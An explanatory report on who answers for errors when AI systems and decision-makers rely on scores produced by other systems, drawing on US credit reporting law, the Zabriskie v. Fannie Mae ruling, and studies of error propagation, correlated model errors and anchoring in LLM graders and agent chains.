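# Accountability when AI systems consume scores produced by other AI systems

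## The parties in a chain of scores

Many organisations make decisions about people using scores, which are numbers, ranks, categories or flags that one system computes and another system or a person uses. Lenders use credit scores, and employers use rankings of job applicants. Often the organisation making the decision bought the score from a second organisation, whose system used data from a third. An error in one company's records can then cause harm through another company's decision, and it may be unclear who had to prevent, find, correct or pay for the error. AI makes such chains more common. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI systems increasingly take the outputs of other AI systems as inputs.

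Credit reporting in the United States is an older arrangement of the same kind, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has governed it since the early 1970s. A mortgage application involves most of the parties.

### One mortgage application

Suppose a woman applies for a mortgage. Four years ago she paid a credit card bill on time, but the bank that issued the card recorded the payment as sixty days late. She is the *person scored*, and the bank is a *furnisher*, an organisation that supplies information about people to credit bureaus.

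Three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on her. The FCRA calls such a company a *consumer reporting agency*, meaning an organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to provide others with reports about them. Her three files may differ. TransUnion's *Behind the Credit Pull*, a guide to the mortgage process, attributes such differences to reporting practices, update cycles and which creditors take part. The false late payment may therefore appear in one file but not the other two.

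When she applies, the lender sends a request to a *reseller*, a company that merges information from other agencies and doesn't keep its own database for producing new reports. The reseller queries all three bureaus at once. Each bureau retrieves its file on her, runs a scoring model over it, and sends back both the file and the score. At this step the bureau is the *score producer*, the organisation whose system computes the score, although someone else usually owns the model.

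For about twenty years, Classic FICO was the only credit score accepted by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Since September 2026, any lender that sells to them may also use VantageScore 4.0, a model created jointly by the three credit bureaus. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that 37% of the conventional applications created that month in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore. He also cites a lender's executive who had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 receive a VantageScore of 708. Two models can score the same borrower 66 points apart with no mistake in anyone's records, so a surprising score is weak evidence of an error.

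Companies can also change roles. A FICO licensing programme now lets resellers calculate FICO scores themselves instead of getting them from the bureaus, so a reseller can also be a score producer. The role names therefore describe what a company does at one point in the chain, and one company can hold several roles.

The reseller's merged document is a *consumer report*, meaning an agency's communication about a person that others use, or expect to use, to judge eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or similar purposes. Nobody has necessarily checked its contents. Fannie Mae's *Types of Credit Reports* (2025) calls the information in a bureau's file "as is", which typically means that the lender's inquiry prompted no update or fresh verification, so the late payment arrives as the bank sent it.

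If the lender plans to sell the loan, the reseller also sends the report to the buyer's underwriting software. Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter, weighs the credit report data with the loan's purpose, its size relative to the house's value, and the borrower's debts relative to income, according to Fannie Mae's *There’s More to Mortgages than Credit Scores*. Such software returns a recommendation such as "approve/eligible" or "refer". That recommendation is itself a score, a category computed partly from a report that already contains three scores.

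The last party is the *decision-maker*, the lender, which considers the recommendation alongside its own criteria and approves or refuses the loan. If it refuses because of the report, it must give the woman an *adverse action notice* telling her so. By now the late payment has passed through the bank, a bureau, the reseller, Fannie Mae and the lender, and another company's model has been applied to it. She has dealt with two of them. If she had used a broker, there would be one more party, because the broker would have ordered the report and had it reissued to whichever lender took the loan.

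### The same shape in hiring

A lawsuit from January 2026 involves a shorter chain with an AI vendor in the middle. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that the company collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the alleged sources include social media profiles and other material scraped from the web, and lists Microsoft and Chevron among the customers. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), from the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the software allegedly attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads the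 application. According to Fortune (2026), the plaintiffs argue that people scored by an AI vendor for a job should be able to see and correct the vendor's information about them, as borrowers can with a credit bureau.

These are allegations, and the dispute is over whether the FCRA covers such a vendor. The applicant is the person scored, the vendor is the score producer and the employer is the decision-maker. The websites have roughly the same role as the bank, but a bank sends its data to a bureau deliberately, while website operators may not know that anyone has scraped theirs.

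Now suppose the employer uses a hiring agent, an AI system that reads applications, draws up a shortlist and books interviews without asking a recruiter at each step. The agent uses the vendor's match score as one of several inputs. It plays the same role as Desktop Underwriter in the mortgage example, and its shortlist is also a score built on a score. If the vendor has confused two people with the same name, the agent receives a 2 instead of a 4 and cannot detect the mistake from the score alone.

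### Many hands and the accountability horizon

In *Accountability in a computerized society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) named four barriers to holding anyone answerable for what computers do: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it. "Many hands" is the problem of attributing responsibility for an outcome that several people caused together. Each did a small part, often competently, and no single part caused the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the same four barriers to machine learning and treats them as still in place.

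Nissenbaum had in mind teams and organisations that write software, sometimes with components from elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has since changed in kind. Developers used to build other people's components into a finished product that they then controlled. Today the components are more often services that run on their owners' machines, and each owner controls its own part and can alter it at any time. Typically no single company controls the whole chain. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which depends on thermometers that other people own.

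No single company can see the whole chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an actor cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with, but past that it may know nothing. A company that supplies a model often does not know what its customers use it for, and the customers often do not know how the supplier trained or tested it. Judging a system's risk takes both kinds of knowledge, and in many chains nobody has both, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk assessments, a common tool of AI regulation, can work well in these settings.

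The horizon can also make faults harder to detect and trace. A fault in one company's service passes into every application that relies on it, and the companies downstream may notice only when their own systems behave oddly. Even then, they may be unable to tell where the fault began. According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, it may be impossible to identify which organisation or combination of organisations was causally responsible for some outputs.

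That conclusion fits some chains better than others, because how far an actor can see along a chain depends on the actor, the chain and the law. A mortgage lender in the United States must give the applicant the name, address and telephone number of every agency whose credit score it used, so the applicant learns who supplied the scores. A job applicant whom a hiring agent drops from a shortlist may not know that a vendor exists. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking the flow of data between companies and requiring AI suppliers to learn who their customers are, as banks must, but they do not expect these measures to overcome the difficulty easily. Credit reporting offers some evidence of what such rules can achieve.

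### The Fair Credit Reporting Act as a test case

The FCRA is the federal law that governs the collection, sale and use of reports about people for decisions such as lending, insurance and hiring. The U.S. Congress passed it on 26 October 1970, with a statement of purpose that called for consumer reporting agencies to adopt "reasonable procedures" for handling information fairly and accurately. The scandals that led to the law also concerned agencies. EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a history by a privacy advocacy group, describes investigators who made up negative information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the law from the start, and according to the FTC (2020), the original statute primarily covered agencies. Furnishers came under it only in 1996, so for 26 years a bank that reported a false late payment had no duty under the Act. The *Fair and Accurate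 Credit Transactions Act of 2003* added a definition of resellers and rules on how they handle disputes, and gave people a right to obtain their credit scores.

The history is useful for thinking about AI because the Act has separate rules for those who supply data, compile it, pass it on and act on it, and a chain of AI systems seems to need a similar division. Its results are also on record. The 2003 law ordered the FTC to study the accuracy of credit reports, and in 2013, more than forty years after Congress first required reasonable procedures, the FTC reported that one person in five had an error on at least one of their three reports. The Act is therefore more useful as evidence than as a model to copy, since it shows where duties of this kind have fallen short as well as where they have helped.

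The FCRA is a limited comparison, mostly because it began as a law about records of fact. A bank statement can show whether the woman paid her card bill on time. A match score of 2 out of 5 is a judgement about how well someone would do in a job they have never held. One can check the data behind it, or whether people with low scores generally do worse, but no document can show that this applicant was really a 4. When Congress met the same difficulty in 2003, it did not require an agency that distributes another company's score to process disputes about the score itself, as distinct from the facts underneath it. Long experience with the FCRA is therefore mostly experience with errors in the inputs.

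AI outputs are also harder to trace. An entry in a credit file leads back to a particular bank. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an AI system can give the same output for many different inputs, so the output alone does not lead back to a unique source. The same is true of a credit score of 642, but a credit bureau keeps a file of the data behind the score, and an AI vendor may not have kept a comparable record.

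The Act also assumes that the score is about a person, who can inspect their file and complain. When a coding agent installs software because a security scanner rated it highly, the score is about the software, so there is no scored person to do this. The mortgage chain is also fairly stable, with much the same kinds of company in the same order for each loan. Cobbe and colleagues describe chains that form afresh each time, as when one service detects a face in a video and calls a second to identify the person and perhaps a third to raise an alert. Rules that attach duties to known roles will be harder to apply where the roles are not set until the system is running.

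### Four ways to answer for an error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists accountability, liability, blame, role and causation among the notions that overlap with responsibility. For a chain of scores, it helps to separate four things an organisation may have to do about an error: prevent it, explain it, correct it and compensate for it. Hopkins and colleagues use a similar division for AI supply chains: prevention, recourse (stopping the harm), repair (correcting it) and reparation (compensating for it). Explanation is listed separately here because a person who does not know where a decision came from cannot ask the right company for the other three.

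In the mortgage example, these tasks fall to different parties. The bank that issued the applicant's old card was best placed to *prevent* the false late payment, since it kept the record. Yet Fannie Mae's *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015) makes the lender responsible for the accuracy of the credit report data that Desktop Underwriter uses, although the lender is three handovers away from the bank's ledger. This makes some sense because the lender can ask the applicant for a bank statement, and Fannie Mae has influence over the lender, whose loans it buys, that it doesn't have over the bank.

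The woman may need to contact several companies to get an explanation of the decision. The notice that Congress wrote for home loan applicants refers questions about a credit score to the agency that supplied it, but says that the agency "plays no part in the decision" and cannot give the reasons for it. The lender has to give those reasons. If the agency merely distributed another company's score, it need not explain the score further and only has to tell her how to contact the developer.

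Correcting the error means changing the bank's record and the bureau's file, and also dealing with the copies. The merged report in the lender's system and the underwriting software's recommendation will not change until someone sends a *correction notice* to those who received the wrong information and a recipient acts on it.

The person who bears the consequences of a mistake may be different from the party that made it. If a bank makes a mistake, a mortgage applicant may lose the house or pay a higher interest rate for thirty years, and the bank may never learn of either.

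## How an error in one score changes the decisions that use it

### Five kinds of error

The false late payment in the mortgage example is an error in the data behind a score. A score can mislead a decision-maker in four other ways, and a check that catches one kind of error often misses the others.

| Error | Example | A check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | A bank records an on-time payment as late | Compare the file with the applicant's bank statement |
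| Wrong computation | The data are right, but faulty software turns them into the wrong number | Recalculate the score with separately written software |
| Wrong person | A vendor merges the work histories of two applicants with the same name | Compare dates of birth and addresses |
| Misreading | A vendor sends a rank on which 1 is best, and the hiring agent treats 5 as best | Compare the vendor's definition with the agent's settings |
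| Unannounced change of version | A vendor replaces its model, and the same CV moves from 3 to 4 | Score a fixed set of test cases every week |

These errors differ in how many people they affect. A mistaken payment record usually affects one person, and mixing up two people's names affects both. A fault in the scoring software can affect everyone the producer scores until somebody notices, as when Equifax sent lenders miscalculated credit scores in 2022.

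Misreadings make it hard to assign responsibility because each company can show that its own part worked. Fannie Mae's underwriting software, for instance, misread a code in some borrowers' credit reports. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, lists passing predictions around as bare numbers among the warning signs of a badly designed system. It argues that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it and how to use the prediction.

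When a supplier changes the version of its scoring model without notice, the new scores may be good, but the decision-maker chose its cut-off for the old ones. The borrowers who scored 642 with FICO and 708 with VantageScore would fail a cut-off of 680 with FICO but pass it with VantageScore. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that when one company's model update breaks another company's product, the second company's only remedy may be to change supplier.

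### How often an error changes a decision

Many errors change nothing. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores 680 or more. Let *s* be the score an applicant would have if all the data and calculations were right, and *t* the threshold. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The decision flips only if the error is large enough, and in the right direction, to carry the score across the threshold. The chance of that is

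Φ(−|*s* − *t*| / σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For an applicant whose score should be 700, with σ = 20, this is Φ(−1), or about 16%. For someone at 685 it is 40%, and for someone at 740 it is about 0.1%. The same unreliable score is close to a coin toss for one applicant and harmless for another. This is also why the FTC's finding that one person in five had an error in a credit report does not mean that one in five received a wrong decision.

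Adding up the formula across all applicants gives an estimate of the total number of wrong decisions. If true scores lie evenly around the threshold, with 0.5% of applicants at each point, the share of flipped decisions is about 0.8 × σ × 0.5%, which is 8% when σ is 20. Doubling the noise doubles the number of flips. Half of the flips are wrongful approvals, and people who wrongly got a loan have little reason to complain. A producer that learns of its errors only through complaints will therefore miss at least half of the ones that changed a decision.

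The formula assumes that errors raise scores as often as they lower them, but a wrongly recorded late payment lowers them. If the bank's mistake takes 30 points off the score of the applicant who should have had 700, her score centres on 670. With the same noise, her chance of refusal rises from 16% to 69%.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1% of loan applications are fraudulent, and a vendor's software flags 95% of the fraudulent ones (its *sensitivity*) and 2% of the honest ones (its *false-positive rate*) as "likely fraud". Of 10,000 applications, 100 are fraudulent and the software flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 293 flagged applications, or 32%, are fraudulent.

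The vendor can truthfully say that its software is right about 98% of applications, but a lender's system that treats the flag as fact will be wrong about two-thirds of the people it turns away for fraud. How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the population. If 10% of applications were fraudulent, 84% of flagged applications would be fraudulent. A vendor may therefore test its flag honestly on one population and sell it to a customer for whom it is usually wrong. To find this out, the customer needs to know the base rate as well as the two error rates.

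Chains of software tend to drop the uncertainty attached to a score. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a hypothetical employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. Software retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, and another company's service predicts a mental health crisis. That prediction triggers a crisis plan, a language model writes a reply that treats the crisis as real, and the employer eventually receives a formal report. The prediction may have been a reasonable guess, but every later step handled it as a fact.

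### Why a shared error is worse

Suppose the applicant who should have scored 700 tries five lenders, each with a cut-off of 680. If the lenders buy scores from five producers whose errors are independent, each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing her, and the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 10,000. If they all buy the same score, that chance is 16%. The average number of wrongful refusals is 0.8 out of five in both cases, but an applicant wrongly refused because of a shared error can't get a loan by trying the other lenders, as she almost always could if the errors were independent.

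A second fraud detector makes a flag more reliable only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. If it had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, 96% of the applications flagged by both would be fraudulent. If it used the same faulty record and always gave the same results, the figure would stay at 32%, even though the two systems agreed.

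Models bought from different companies still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than one who picks two mediocre ones.

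Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to rank 60 CVs for real job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of a model's ranking. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure isn't a measure of wrongful exclusion.

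Shared models can also help some applicants. In a second simulation, each firm hired one person, so the number of jobs was fixed. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. But applying to more firms helped less under a shared model. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. A shared model may therefore be good for the average successful applicant and still leave a person it has misjudged with few ways to overcome the mistake.

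### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to score another's output, then use the scores to help choose models, train them or decide which answers to release. Errors that the two models share distort these scores predictably, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer marks that answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

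A second grader may not catch the first one's errors, even when the two are designed differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers that return only probabilities and three language models that reason before giving a verdict. The graders assessed 5,003 items that people had already marked, including learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. On the items where a classifier called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

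Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated what would happen if a classifier graded everything and passed its least certain verdicts to a language model. Even with the best cut-offs, chosen in hindsight, this would have improved on the strongest single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points. Part of the overlap in the graders' errors may come from the human marks. On most of the sets with graded scales, Jev and all the language models marked lower than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Even then, adding another grader would not reveal a convention that all the graders lack.

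### Models that receive another system's score

The graders above worked separately. In a chain, the second model often sees the first one's result, and several experiments from 2026 suggest that this makes the second model worse at checking that result.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, in 192,000 attempted evaluations. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. A larger fall in the average grade did not always bring a larger fall in the pass rate. DeepSeek-R1's average fell slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's, but its pass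 rate fell by 4.4 points and Qwen's by 8.9. This would follow from the threshold calculation if more of Qwen's grades lay close to 4.

Another experiment used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had labelled by hand. The company's original classifier had been wrong about 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the experimenters supplied a false label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without the label, but it switched to the false label on 17 of them, or about 10%.

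A warning to disregard earlier scores removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but it did not reduce the shift in a separate test on one graded text. Asking the model to reason step by step made that shift larger. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Leaving out the earlier score avoids the problem when the second model's job is to check the first, but a hiring agent that needs the vendor's score as an input can't leave it out.

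The effect of an error also depends on its direction. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. Some prompts included notes from a code-analysis tool, and some of those notes were false. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. False assurances are therefore more dangerous in this setting, and nobody is likely to dispute them.

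Liu and Gao found no wording of the main prompt that reliably solved this. The instruction that had worked best in development failed on new examples. It helped more to have the model compare each note with the code in a separate step before the audit, and then show it which notes had failed. With false assurances, this step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and about half as much for a second, where the gain was not statistically significant.

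A possible explanation comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, who ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. They first measured how probable a model considered each answer to a question. Then they supplied an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator, and measured the probabilities again. Their results fit a simple rule for the odds between the supplied answer and any alternative:

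final log-odds = *w* × initial log-odds + boost from the outside source.

A receiver that combined the evidence by the rules of probability would have *w* = 1, giving its initial estimate full weight. On arithmetic problems, measured values of *w* were between 0.20 and 0.65. With *w* = 0.4, a model whose initial odds were 100 to 1 against the calculator's answer would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1 before adding the boost.

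The initial odds still affect the result, so the receiving model is most likely to accept a wrong answer when it was already inclined to make the same mistake. If two companies' models tend to fail on the same cases, a disproportionate share of the errors that one passes to the other will be those the other is least likely to reject. Kawada and Kellis found that such errors did more harm than equally frequent random ones.

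A model that can recognise an error may still rely on it. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence. Showing that a model can spot bad inputs, as a vendor might, therefore does not show that it will ignore them in use.

### Longer chains

An error can become harder to find as more systems process it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Each saw only the previous agent's output. The experimenters altered 346 figures after the first step. In one example, they changed Boeing's cost of sales from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent correctly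 calculated an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the third gave a plausible explanation, supply chain disruptions, for an increase that had not happened.

GPT-4o, working without the source documents, detected 72.0% of the altered figures after the first step and 50.9% after the last. Singh and Pawar then tested an automatic check that compared figures with reference values. With one check at the end, 58.4% of the errors survived, barely fewer than the 60.7% that survived with no check. With a check after every agent, 16.2% survived. This comparison somewhat favors the early checks, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. In 32.7% of the cases the early checks caught, the next agent was told about the error and dropped the wrong figure but failed to pass on the right one, leaving a gap in the report.

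*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It tested 500 chains of language models on questions from ten fields. In chains of three, an index of unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, so later models removed more unsupported claims than they added. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

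The difference probably comes from the information the later models had. Jamshidi and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions and gave every model the original question and all the earlier answers. Singh and Pawar's later agents received only the previous agent's text, and they could not have used general knowledge to work out what Boeing spent in a given year. A credit score is like the Boeing figure because it depends on facts that are not general knowledge, such as whether a particular card payment arrived on time.

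Explanations can also become less accurate along a chain of models. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins and colleagues consider a hiring tool in which one company's model extracts text from a CV, a second company's model rates the candidate, and a third company's model makes a recommendation. Each company can estimate how much its own model's output would change if an input changed slightly, and the last company can multiply these estimates together to explain the final result. But each estimate contains some error, and Hopkins and colleagues prove that the combined error can grow exponentially with the number of models. A rejected applicant who relied on the combined explanation might therefore work hard on the wrong qualification. In simulated chains of small neural networks, getting a better result by following the combined explanation generally required larger changes than following an explanation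 computed from the whole system.

### How correcting a score can do harm

Correcting an error in one person's record is usually safe, but correcting the model that produces everyone's scores is riskier, because other systems may have adapted to the fault.

A vendor's credit score might be 40 points too high for people with short credit histories. Lender A trains its own model on the score and on its customers' repayments. Customers with short histories repay less often than their scores suggest, so the model learns to subtract 40 points for them. An applicant who should score 700 gets 740 from the vendor. The model's deduction, which would be an error if the vendor's score were accurate, cancels the vendor's error and brings the score back to 700. The lender's cut-off is 680, so it approves the loan.

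The vendor then discovers the fault and fixes it without telling anyone. The same applicant now gets a correct score of 700, but Lender A's model still subtracts 40, so the lender refuses her at 660. It will wrongly refuse everyone with a short history whose true score is at least 680 but below 720. Lender B, which used the vendor's score without adjustment, had been wrongly approving people with short histories whose true scores were between 640 and 680, and the fix ends those errors. The vendor can't tell from its own records which lender adjusts its scores.

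Lender A can retrain its model, but it needs to know that something has changed and when. If half of its training data came from before the repair and half from after, with nothing to distinguish them, the model would learn to subtract about 20 points, which is wrong for every new applicant with a short history.

Sculley and colleagues warned that silently correcting a miscalibrated signal can abruptly harm a model that has been fitted to the miscalibration. They described two features of large systems that make this danger worse. The first is *undeclared consumers*, systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge, perhaps by reading it from a shared file or log. The owner cannot warn them of a change or predict its effects on them. Engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is convenient, so undeclared consumers are likely to appear unless something, such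 as access controls, prevents it.

The second is the *correction cascade*. When a team's problem differs slightly from one that an existing model solves, the quickest solution is to learn a small correction to that model's output. Lender A's adjustment is such a correction. If a third company buys Lender A's adjusted score and learns its own adjustment, the vendor's repair makes both adjustments inaccurate, and any repair Lender A makes does the same to the third company's. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. A producer then has a reason to leave a known error uncorrected, and its customers may prefer that it does.

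Retraining everything downstream does not always solve the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied software of the kind used in self-driving cars, in which one model estimates distances from a pair of camera images and two others use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. They reduced the first model's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and then retrained the detectors. On a standard measure of precision, one type of detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 for pedestrians. A second type got slightly worse at detecting cars and barely changed for pedestrians.

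The two declines seem to have different causes. The new distance model was better on average but worse for distant objects, and most of the cars were far away. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate, but the detector had also trained on more distant people, whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the improved distances helped, and precision rose from 30.53 to 34.20. A credit score could fail in the first way if a new version predicted repayment better across the whole population but worse for people with scores near 680, the only people for whom small differences in the score affect this lender's decisions.

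The usual engineering precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the old version until the downstream team has tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues list two drawbacks: the old version can go stale, and maintaining several versions takes work. When the scores are about people, a lender using a stale version also keeps making decisions with a number its producer knows is wrong. Lender B's customers would benefit from an immediate repair and Lender A's from a delay, so the vendor cannot choose a date that suits both unless it first tells the lenders what it is about to change.

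## Which score producers US credit reporting law covers

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), consumer reporting agencies have the main duties to keep information accurate, show people their files and investigate their disputes. A score producer has these duties only if it meets the Act's definition of an agency. Fannie Mae's misreading of a payment code led to several lawsuits over that definition. These cases are relevant to AI vendors because Fannie Mae, like many vendors, had built software that turned other companies' data into a recommendation.

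### The two definitions

The most important of these rulings is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. The court divided the Act's definition of an agency, in section 1681a(f), into two parts. The company must regularly engage in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers, and it must do so "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". Because either activity is enough for the first part, a company that only runs a model over data that others collected could satisfy it.

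To be a consumer report under section 1681a(d), a communication by a consumer reporting agency must bear on a person's credit, character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. That list is broad enough to include a label such as "introvert". The communication must also be used, expected to be used or collected as a factor, though not necessarily the only one, in deciding the person's eligibility for personal credit or insurance, for employment, or for another purpose that the Act authorises. Employment purposes include promotion and retention as well as hiring.

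The two definitions refer to each other. An agency is a company whose purpose is to furnish consumer reports, and a consumer report is something that an agency communicates. An expected use in lending or hiring is enough to make an agency's communication a consumer report, but it does not make the sender an agency, because that depends on the sender's purpose. A score that every lender uses could therefore fall outside the Act if its producer made it for some other reason.

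### A short sale read as a foreclosure

In April 2008 Richard and Kristin Zabriskie sold their home in a *short sale*, in which the lender agrees to accept sale proceeds that are less than the mortgage debt. Four years later they tried to refinance the mortgage on their next house. Fannie Mae would not buy a loan made within two years of a borrower's short sale or seven years of a foreclosure, so the short sale no longer disqualified their loan, though a foreclosure on the same date would have.

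The credit bureaus had no payment code for a short sale. They recorded the Zabriskies' sale under various codes, including code 9 three times, and added remarks explaining that the creditor had accepted the sale amount. Fannie Mae knew that the bureaus used the codes inconsistently, but it had programmed Desktop Underwriter to report a foreclosure, or a handover of the house to avoid one, whenever it found a code 9, regardless of the remarks.

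Lenders considering the couple's application obtained eight reports from the software, which Fannie Mae calls DU Findings. Three correctly listed the short sale but also listed a foreclosure that had never happened, and these carried the recommendation "Refer with Caution". Two lenders refused the couple, although Kristin Zabriskie had told them that the sale was not a foreclosure. A lender could still have assessed the application by hand, but most don't, because a loan that Fannie Mae is unlikely to buy ties up the lender's money. The Zabriskies could not refinance between May 2012 and August 2013.

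The couple sued Fannie Mae for failing to follow reasonable procedures to keep its information accurate, a duty that applies only to consumer reporting agencies. The trial court ruled that Fannie Mae was one. A jury awarded the couple $30,000, and the court added about $721,000 for their legal fees and costs. The Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment by two votes to one, so the couple lost both the jury award and the money for fees and costs.

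Judge Wallace, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information. He took the required purpose to mean an actual intention to provide consumer reports, and held that Fannie Mae lacked it. In his view, Fannie Mae intended only to tell lenders whether it would buy a loan. It published a manual of its buying rules for the same reason.

The Zabriskies had argued that the court should judge purpose by results, since some lenders would inevitably use the findings to decide whether to lend at all. They relied partly on a case about a California ban on products made by force-feeding birds "for the purpose of enlarging" their livers, in which the same court had considered the nature of the feeding and not the farmer's motives. Wallace answered that force-feeding is a process and cannot intend anything, whereas the Act defines an agency as a "person",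 which includes companies.

He also thought Congress had not meant to cover Fannie Mae. An agency must show people their files and provide trained staff to explain them, but Congress had designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers.

Two years earlier, another Ninth Circuit panel had reached a different result over the same fault. In *McCalmont v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2017), the panel held that another couple had plausibly alleged that Fannie Mae was an agency. The decision was unpublished, so later courts did not have to follow it, and the panel ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient for the lawsuit to continue.

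Judge Bea, dissenting in *McCalmont*, objected that any bank that declined to buy a loan and gave its reasons could become an agency, answerable directly to the borrower. The majority replied that a bank would qualify only if it regularly handled such information for the purpose of furnishing reports. Bea's objection does show why the purpose requirement is useful, since companies would have a reason to stop explaining their decisions to business partners if doing so were enough to bring them under the Act.

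### Judge Lasnik's dissent

Judge Lasnik, the dissenter in *Zabriskie*, accepted part of the majority's argument. He thought the couple would probably have had no case if Fannie Mae had only told lenders whether it would buy the loan. But Fannie Mae had also told lenders that the couple had been through a foreclosure. In his view, it acted as a consumer reporting agency by making that statement about the couple's history.

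The majority wrote that the software added nothing about the borrowers that a lender or bureau had not already supplied. Lasnik pointed out that no bureau had reported a foreclosure. The majority replied in a footnote that the "foreclosure" message meant only that the credit report contained a certain payment code. This reply is weak because a lender who reads "foreclosure" learns something quite different from one who reads "code 9 or its equivalent".

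To assess Fannie Mae's purpose, Lasnik examined the findings that lenders received. These ran to five or six pages, covered the borrower's credit history, risk factors, debts, employment and income, and ended in one of three recommendations: "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" or "Refer with Caution". Two recommendations would have been enough if Fannie Mae had wanted only to say whether it would buy the loan. "Approve/Ineligible" meant that the risk was acceptable but Fannie Mae would not buy the loan. That is useful mainly to a lender deciding whether to make the loan anyway, and it is the best evidence in the case that Fannie Mae meant to inform lending decisions as well as its own purchases.

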